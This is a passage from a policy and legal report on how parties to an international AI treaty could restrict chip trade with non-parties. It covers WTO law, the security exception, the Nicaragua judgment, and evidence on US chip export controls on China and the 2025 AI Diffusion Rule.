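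American officials had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the complainants. They gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants about four months. They also required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same rules as the United States, and turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat that caught it had used the approved device.

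The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and it opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again because the ban was still in place. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States, although the talks had not produced a treaty. It held that a serious attempt to negotiate was enough, so a country cannot defeat a ban simply by refusing to sign a treaty.

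De Anzizu concludes that WTO rules do not prevent treaties from restricting trade with non-parties, as long as the restrictions mirror those among parties. That is a reasonable guide for drafters, but the law is less settled than it suggests, because no WTO tribunal has ruled on a treaty's trade ban against a non-party. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a WTO panel declined to take a biosafety treaty into account because some of the countries in the dispute, including the United States, had not joined it. If other panels do the same, an AI treaty would not automatically excuse a ban on a non-party's goods, and the treaty's parties would have to justify the ban under the GATT's exceptions.

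A ban based on a non-party's behaviour would have the best chance of being lawful. The parties could close their markets to AI hardware from countries that allowed unrestricted training runs and admit hardware from any non-party that observed the limits and let inspectors verify this. However, a non-party's main AI export is unlikely to be hardware. The country could sell access to its models over the internet, which a separate WTO agreement on services covers. Some of a country's obligations under that agreement depend on which service sectors it has promised to open, so the same ban on access to models could be lawful for one party and unlawful for another.

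### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern arms or other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. A separate paragraph covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

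Governments disagreed for decades about whether a tribunal could review such a claim. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. Russia had restricted road and rail freight from Ukraine crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel could not review the restrictions because they served Russia's essential security.

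The panel disagreed with Russia about its own powers but upheld the restrictions. It held that a tribunal must decide for itself whether a war or emergency exists. If one does, the government may define its own security interests, as long as it does so in good faith, and may choose any measures plausibly connected with them. The panel found that the conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 was clearly an emergency and that limiting trade across the border was a plausible response.

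Some claims fail this test. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because the worldwide glut of metal that the United States cited was not an emergency in international relations. The American government refused to accept the rulings and maintains that only it can judge its own security.

Restrictions on chips are harder to justify than restrictions on uranium because the GATT has a security exception for nuclear materials but none for computing. Restrictions on sales to an army or its suppliers could come under the exception for military supplies. A ban on sales to civilian data centres would have to be justified by an emergency, which is easier to show against a military rival than against a friendly country that has merely declined to sign. If a holdout were close to building a system that other governments had good reason to think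 could cause a catastrophe, a panel might well find an emergency. A permanent ban covering every non-party from the day the treaty took effect would be harder to defend on these grounds.

### Refusing to sell

General international law leaves states free to choose their trading partners. In 1985 the United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, whose left-wing government it opposed. It had already stopped economic aid, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent and armed the contra rebels. Nicaragua admitted that some of the economic measures were lawful in themselves but argued that together they amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs.

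The International Court of Justice rejected that argument. It condemned the support for the contras as intervention but said it could not regard the economic measures as a breach of the principle of non-intervention. It added that a state need not continue trading with another "longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to.

In this case the two countries had such a treaty. They had promised each other freedom of commerce in 1956, and either had to give a year's notice to end the agreement. The United States gave notice on the day it announced the embargo, but did not wait out the year. By 12 votes to 3, the International Court of Justice held that the embargo broke the treaty. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security, but the judges reasoned that they could examine that claim themselves because the text did not refer to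 what a party *considers* necessary. They found no evidence that Nicaragua's long-standing policies had suddenly become a threat in May 1985. The GATT does contain the word "considers", which gives governments more discretion.

A government planning to cut off trade with a holdout should first check its old commercial treaties with that state. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice relied on a 1955 treaty to order the United States to let certain humanitarian and aviation goods reach Iran. The American government announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

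Between WTO members, Article XI of the GATT is the main obstacle to a refusal to sell, because it covers exports as well as imports. In 2014 China lost a case on this point, brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan against its export quotas on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. Security controls have been harder to challenge. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against it, and the GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. Governments have controlled exports of arms, chemicals and nuclear goods for decades, and few have seriously argued that trade law forbids these controls.

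China is now making a version of Czechoslovakia's argument against US chip controls. On 12 December 2022 it asked the United States for consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative, the complaint covers controls on advanced chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and related services and technology. The Sun's *China starts WTO dispute against US chip export curbs* reported that China's commerce ministry said the controls threatened global supply chains, and Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, reported the ministry's objection that the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far. The US government replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*.

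Taiwan asked to join the consultations in January 2023, citing its 26 per cent share of the world's semiconductor revenue. Russia also asked, but the United States refused because of the invasion of Ukraine, as WTTL's *Russia not welcome at US China table* reported.

China could have requested a panel 60 days after it asked for consultations, but apparently has not. It would gain little from winning. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments, so the American government could appeal a ruling and leave the dispute unresolved indefinitely. China may also not want a narrow reading of the security exception, since it gave national security as a reason for its own controls on gallium.

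The legal case for refusing to sell chips to a state that hasn't joined the treaty is therefore fairly strong. That state could make a respectable argument under Article XI, but it would have to overcome the security exception and then find a way to enforce a ruling in its favor.

### Stopping resale by another country's firms

A refusal to sell achieves little if a buyer in another country can pass the goods on. Exporting governments therefore often claim the right to license re-exports, which means regulating companies abroad. A state's jurisdiction, or legal power to make and enforce rules, covers its own territory and citizens. It also extends to some conduct abroad that has serious effects at home or threatens the state's security, but states disagree about how far. A state may not send officials to enforce its rules in another country without that country's permission.

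The best-known clash came in 1982, when the United States tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. It forbade European subsidiaries of American firms, and European firms using American technology under licence, to supply equipment for the pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality and that American origin did not put them under American law. A Dutch court ordered a subsidiary in the Netherlands to honour its contract despite the ban, and the American government lifted the restrictions that November.

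American re-export controls have grown since then, and many governments tolerate or cooperate with them, although few have accepted the legal theory behind them. The European Union and China have laws that can forbid companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, so a company may have to break one government's law to comply with another's.

A firmer way to prevent resale is for the buyer to promise in its contract not to resell and for its government to confirm the promise, as nuclear suppliers require. Another is for the producing countries to join the agreement and make their own companies comply. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all took part, none of them would need to extend its law far beyond its borders to control the first sale of a leading chip. Resale by a trader in a country outside the agreement would remain a problem. The parties could still stop supplying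 that trader, which is an ordinary refusal to sell and much easier to justify than fining it for a sale abroad.

### Disabling equipment and using force

*Pacta tertiis* makes it hard to legally justify acting against equipment a holdout already has. International law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. But a holdout that ignores a treaty it never joined has not broken that treaty, so the parties cannot cite its conduct as a breach that justifies countermeasures.

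The parties might rely instead on the customary duty not to let activities on one's territory seriously harm other countries. Governments developed this duty mainly for pollution and similar physical damage. A holdout would reply that a training run has harmed nobody so far and that experts disagree about the danger. Even if the parties won that argument, they could not use force as a countermeasure. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that even if Nicaragua had armed rebels in El Salvador, only El Salvador, as the victim, could have taken proportionate countermeasures, and the United States could not intervene by force.

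Disabling chips remotely might be lawful if the buyer had accepted the possibility when it bought them. For example, a seller could require chips to renew a licence over the internet, and stop renewing it if the buyer broke the terms. Hidden code that destroyed the chips would be much harder to defend. France considers that a hostile cyber operation can violate a separate rule protecting state sovereignty, while Britain has denied that such a rule exists for cyberspace. But many lawyers would treat an operation that caused serious physical damage as a use of force.

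Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids force against another state. The accepted exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments also claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but building a data centre is not an attack, and its owner may not intend one. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, it argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. A draft AI agreement that allows "protective actions" against outsiders can only settle what its parties will do together, so it cannot make an attack on a non-party lawful.

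The parties may search ships carrying chips in their own ports, but on the high seas they generally need the flag state's permission. The German owner of the *BBC China*, which was carrying the Khan network's parts to Libya, agreed to divert it to an Italian port, so nobody had to seize it at sea.

### Lawful refusal or unlawful intervention

Many governments still reject the idea that economic pressure is lawful whenever no treaty forbids it. In a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, the UN General Assembly said that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. Deciding whether to join a treaty is one of those rights. On this view, a trade ban meant to force a government to sign is unlawful intervention, even if each refusal to trade would be lawful on its own. The General Assembly has called for an end to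 the American embargo on Cuba almost every year since 1992, by 187 votes to 2 in 2024.

Defenders of economic pressure reply that intervention requires coercion, and that declining to do business leaves the other state free to choose. They can cite the Nicaragua judgment, issued sixteen years after the declaration, in which the International Court of Justice found that a near-total American trade embargo did not breach the customary principle of non-intervention. The General Assembly's votes on the Cuba embargo are also ambiguous, because the resolutions object to American penalties on companies from other countries as well as to the refusal to trade.

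Some rich countries no longer take the permissive view. A 2023 European Union law allows retaliation when another country restricts trade to force a policy on the EU or one of its members. European governments that restricted unrelated trade to push a holdout into an AI treaty would have to explain how this differed from the coercion their own law targets.

The Nicaragua judgment is still the better guide to the law, but it is less helpful for some measures than for others. Withholding chips that a state could use for the dangerous activity is a refusal to contribute to that activity, whether or not the state joins the treaty. Cutting off its food imports or bank payments until it signs is much closer to what the 1970 declaration condemns. An exemption for non-parties that follow the treaty's rules would help in both cases, because they could regain trade without joining.

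## United States chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China, and for most of that time its default has been to refuse. China has money, engineers and its own chip industry, so the controls are the best available test of what withholding supply can do to a major power. So far they have left China with far less compute than the United States. But many restricted chips have reached China anyway, and Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than one would expect from the difference in compute.

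### How the controls work

BIS, the American export-control office, scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do in a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip generally runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps a designer from changing the score by quoting the speed for a different length.

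The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Connection speed matters because developers spread large training runs over thousands of chips.

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, outside ordinary American jurisdiction. BIS reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC depends on American design software and machines, so it needs BIS's permission to send a covered chip to China, whoever designed it. The United States had used this approach against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Taiwan went along with the American claim of jurisdiction, unlike European governments in the Soviet pipeline dispute, and TSMC could not easily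 have replaced the American tools.

The 2022 rule also restricted exports of American chipmaking machines and stopped Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence. Chinese factories could still have turned to Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so the three governments negotiated parallel limits in early 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the better models of the previous generation. These limits rest on Dutch and Japanese law, so either government could lift its own.

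### Four years of changing limits

Nvidia redesigned its products to fit each threshold. After the 2022 rule, it sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but the same processing speed as the originals. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and began limiting performance per square millimetre of chip as well as total performance. Nvidia then made the H20, whose total performance score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 that would have required a licence. The H20 also had faster memory than the much more powerful H100, which made it good at running trained models.

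| Date | Change | Best Nvidia data-centre chip open to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips with high TPP and fast connections | A800, later H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits on TPP and performance density | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Weaker chips only |
| July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of stronger chips | H200 |

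John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, immediately objected to the July 2025 reversal, calling the H20 a powerful chip that had helped companies like DeepSeek to rise, Wccftech reported. That December, President Donald Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's score. Moolenaar (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary that China could gain millions of chips generations ahead of anything it could make.

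### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the president's decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit, at about 40,000.

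An exporter that wants this treatment must certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or use up factory capacity that they need
- total shipments of the product to China will stay within half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access
- an independent American laboratory will test samples before export

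For example, if American customers had received two million of a given chip, the exporter could send China up to one million. The exporter must also list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places.

The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the country on their way to China. The government collected a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. It probably required this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

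The decision was controversial in Washington. At a congressional hearing that month, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, while the White House's technology adviser defended them, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

### What China bought

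Companies asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals, granted between December 2025 and May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

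Very few of the chips reached mainland China. Nvidia did not ship its first H200s to China until August 2026, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). By then Beijing had introduced its own import licences. It required companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland, as *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported.

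Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. According to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia gave no reason, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, about a tenth of the price of a current Nvidia chip. Either the stock in Hong Kong is smaller than reported or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold.

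Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, fewer than one in twenty of the chips BIS had approved. For much of 2026, then, the Chinese government limited the legal supply more than the American government did.

### The gap in computing power

The clearest evidence of the controls' effect comes from satellite photographs of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on the buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then inferred from Huawei's sales over time that the site probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

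Together these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that researchers use as a common unit, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 per cent. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

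Horinger is now about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024, so China's biggest sites are a little over two years behind. The gap is likely to grow, because the size of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will take more than a year to grow by about three-quarters, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

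China has much less AI computing power than the United States, and a shortage of chips explains this better than a shortage of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. The gap is much wider in AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of those surveyed, and China 15 per cent. The controls are probably the main reason for the chip shortage, but nobody can say how many chips China would have bought without them.

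A state can be far behind the leader and still reach a dangerous level of capability. An H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second. If Horinger's chips spent 100 days on one training run at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would complete about 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). That is twenty times the threshold above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Chip controls have therefore limited how far China can scale, but they have not kept it below the kind of ceiling that an AI agreement might set.

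### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between models is smaller and harder to measure. In July 2026 British and American government institutes compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with that of leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
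|---|---|---|
| Full control gained through 41 recent browser-engine flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it once broke through a whole company network without help, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The test covers one skill, so it cannot be used to estimate a general lag in months. It is also weak evidence of what China can do with domestic chips alone, because Moonshot reportedly rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Grunewald says financing documents describe the arrangement, but Moonshot disputes them.

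Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with more efficient methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this undermines the controls as a whole, since DeepSeek produced a highly competitive model much more cheaply than its American rivals. But American companies can adopt efficient methods too, and apply them with far more compute. Chinese industry leaders still seem to see the chip shortage as a problem. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) found them playing down hopes of overtaking the United States.

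### Smuggled chips

Visitors to Chinese electronics markets could find restricted Nvidia chips in 2025. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) includes interviews with the middlemen who sold them and the workshops that repaired them. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a Chinese data centre had a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's newest and largest products, which holds 72 Blackwell chips. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) cites procurement records showing that universities on the American blacklist also obtained Nvidia chips.

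Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four American smuggling prosecutions since 2025, which together involved hundreds of millions of dollars. In March 2026 prosecutors brought a larger case, charging a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok company, OBON, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers in that case. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. In Singapore the head of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, is on trial for running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

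The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from legal business. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting chips to Chinese companies for remote use was generally legal. But when Nvidia checked in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia says it has since located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies any smuggling.

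The highest estimate of the total comes from Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They calculate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, in Tom's Hardware, puts this at up to 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. A Blackwell rack uses about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so if most of the chips were Blackwells, the number would be closer to 800,000.

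Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. The mismatch shows that servers reach China through other countries, but it doesn't show that they contain restricted chips, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

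Nanos and colleagues use price to distinguish AI servers from other servers. The average server arriving from Indonesia or Malaysia costs $350,000 to $450,000, more than the average for servers going to the United States, and the price jumped in 2026. Only AI servers normally cost that much. This is good evidence that many of the shipments contain AI chips, though an average cannot show how many, or whether any were licensed.

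Trade data also accounts for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. The suspicious shipments come to about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would need 0.2 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate covers other years and routes and depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, so outsiders cannot check it.

Other estimates also suggest large-scale smuggling. Two people who know Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, say she helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips. The American government suspects her of spying for China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. His figure includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rented legally. A separate American rule of November 2026 addresses such rentals.

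If 800,000 smuggled Blackwell chips had reached China, they would provide about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power, at about 2.5 per chip. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026, but less than a tenth of Nvidia's output for the year, which is about 23 million. Smuggling on this scale would mean that the controls had failed to keep the best chips out of China, but they would still have kept it well behind the United States.

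### Huawei and DeepSeek

China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Ascend chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 total amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. BIS approved almost exactly 880,000 chips for China in six months. If most were H200s, which each count as one H100-equivalent, the approved chips would provide about as much compute as Huawei's entire 2026 output.

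Even Huawei's output depends on foreign parts. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, which Huawei could not legally use, and the chip's memory came from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will contain imported high-bandwidth memory, either smuggled or stockpiled. It estimates that another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

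Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million units of this memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. If an AI agreement announced a chip ban years ahead, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade bans, a country that stayed out would have time to stockpile chips.

The stockpile should run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Its factories also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so their transistors are likely to stay about half as dense as TSMC's until at least 2030. Other Chinese designers are improving. Iluvatar CoreX has reported that its new chip beats Nvidia's H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But these designers all compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

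Software is also a problem, as DeepSeek's experience shows. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. According to SemiAnalysis, Western chips at one point still generated most of the text produced by DeepSeek's models.

However, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would provide about as much compute as Horinger has now.

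In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A small country that lost access to American chips therefore could not, for now, simply buy Chinese ones.

### Buying time or speeding up self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve an American lead while it matters most. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would need to increase production thirteenfold to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, and it has no prospect of doing so while it is short of memory and advanced machines. The Council overstates the gap, however, when it claims that even a hundredfold increase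 by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output.

Critics reply that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in April 2026 that conceding China was "a disservice to our country". Chinese developers used to prefer Nvidia, partly because its software was far better. When they have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults that the company can fix, which makes the chips more attractive to other customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

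China would have pursued its own chips without the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before they began, and its limits on H200 imports show that it will restrict American chips even when they are available. The controls instead changed the behaviour of private companies, which had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia's chips. That change is incomplete, because many still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

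Both sides could be right about different periods. The evidence suggests that the controls will hold China back until 2030, since Huawei's chips are likely to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's even if Huawei meets its own targets. After that, a Chinese industry with better memory, mature software and customers who have few alternatives could make further controls useless. Whether the delay was worth it depends on what the United States and its allies do with the time, and on whether the most dangerous AI systems arrive before or after 2030.

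The limits on machines probably caused more of the delay than the limits on chips. Smugglers can hide servers among ordinary freight, but an advanced lithography machine fills a large room, and ASML knows every customer and supplies the engineers who keep it running. The limits on machines also changed less often than those on chips. Chatham House says US reversals on chips have made planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose cooperation the policy needs.

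### No terms for lifting the controls

China could not have ended the controls by changing how it develops AI, because the United States never told it what change would be enough. By contrast, South Korea could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining, Belize regained its tuna market by policing its boats, and India obtained uranium in return for a list of commitments. The January 2026 rule's conditions apply to exporters and their customers, and none concerns the size of training runs, safety tests by developers or visits by inspectors.

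The United States relaxed the controls for reasons unrelated to restraint in AI. Nvidia lobbied for months, and Trump announced the H200 sales after a summit with President Xi Jinping. In 2025 the commerce secretary linked the return of Nvidia's chips to China's willingness to resume exporting materials that American industry needed. If Chinese officials drew a lesson from this, it was probably that counter-pressure works.

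The controls therefore provide good evidence about denial but almost none about inducement, because nobody has yet offered China a dependable supply of the best chips in return for limits on AI that inspectors could verify. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 is weak evidence that a major power no longer wants what the suppliers have to offer, since the H200 was an older chip, sold with a 25 per cent tariff by a government that had changed its policy on such sales three times in a year.

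## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS set terms on which almost every country except China and a few others could buy advanced AI chips. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world. It also specified who was exempt, how many chips each country could have and what a company had to do to get more. No government has come closer to writing a worldwide system of conditional chip supply. But the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

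### Three groups of countries

The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted 18 allies from the licence requirement: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These include every other government with a leading firm in the chip supply chain, so BIS did not ration chips to any government whose cooperation it needed.

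BIS would by default refuse licences for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an American arms embargo. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries between these two groups, and the rule capped the number of chips they could import. This middle group included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil.

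A company's treatment depended on where it had its headquarters as well as where it wanted the chips. The German branch of a Polish company could not use Germany's exemption, and BIS would treat a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia as Chinese. Companies that qualified had to promise not to pass the chips to a company from outside the allied group without BIS's permission.

### What Poland could have bought

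Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union, but it was not one of the 18 allies. The rule set its limits in TPP, the American measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, which gives these figures for Polish buyers:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
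| Ordinary licences, if Poland gave the United States assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for the whole country | 100,000 |
| Approved Polish data-centre operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, for each company | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

A Polish university could therefore have bought 1,700 H100s a year after signing a statement about their use. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* added together a buyer's purchases from all sellers and counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. But unrelated buyers each had their own allowance, and BIS counted only licensed chips towards the national cap. Twenty unrelated buyers, or a smuggler with twenty convincing front companies, could have imported 34,000 H100s a year without using any of Poland's 50,000. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule but asked BIS to lower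 the 1,700-chip limit.

Larger orders needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its cap and normally refuse after that. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also estimates the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Because BIS set the cap in computing power, Poland could have had only about 20,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which score about 40,000 each. The cap would also have stayed the same for three years, however fast demand grew.

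The Polish government could have doubled the cap by giving the United States assurances about security. To exceed the doubled cap, Poland would have needed data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance.

### Approved data-centre operators

BIS already had a validated end-user programme, under which it vetted certain foreign companies once and then let them receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2024 it opened the programme to data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that this replaced many individual licences with one general authorisation for each approved operator. Applicants had to describe their security plans, their network and its suppliers, and how they trained staff in export controls. Their governments also had to discuss assurances with the US Commerce and State Departments, according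 to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

The Diffusion Rule split this approval into two kinds. A national authorisation let a company from any country outside the embargoed group operate in one country, up to the company limits in the table. If the company came from outside the allied group, its government also needed an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke the authorisation if either government ended that arrangement.

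Only companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get a universal authorisation. It let them build data centres almost anywhere, provided they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power within the allied group and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's basic cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for approved operators did not count towards the national cap. Inviting in an American cloud company would therefore often have been the easiest way for a middle-group country to get more computing power, though the company would have controlled it.

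Approved operators had to meet strict conditions, including:

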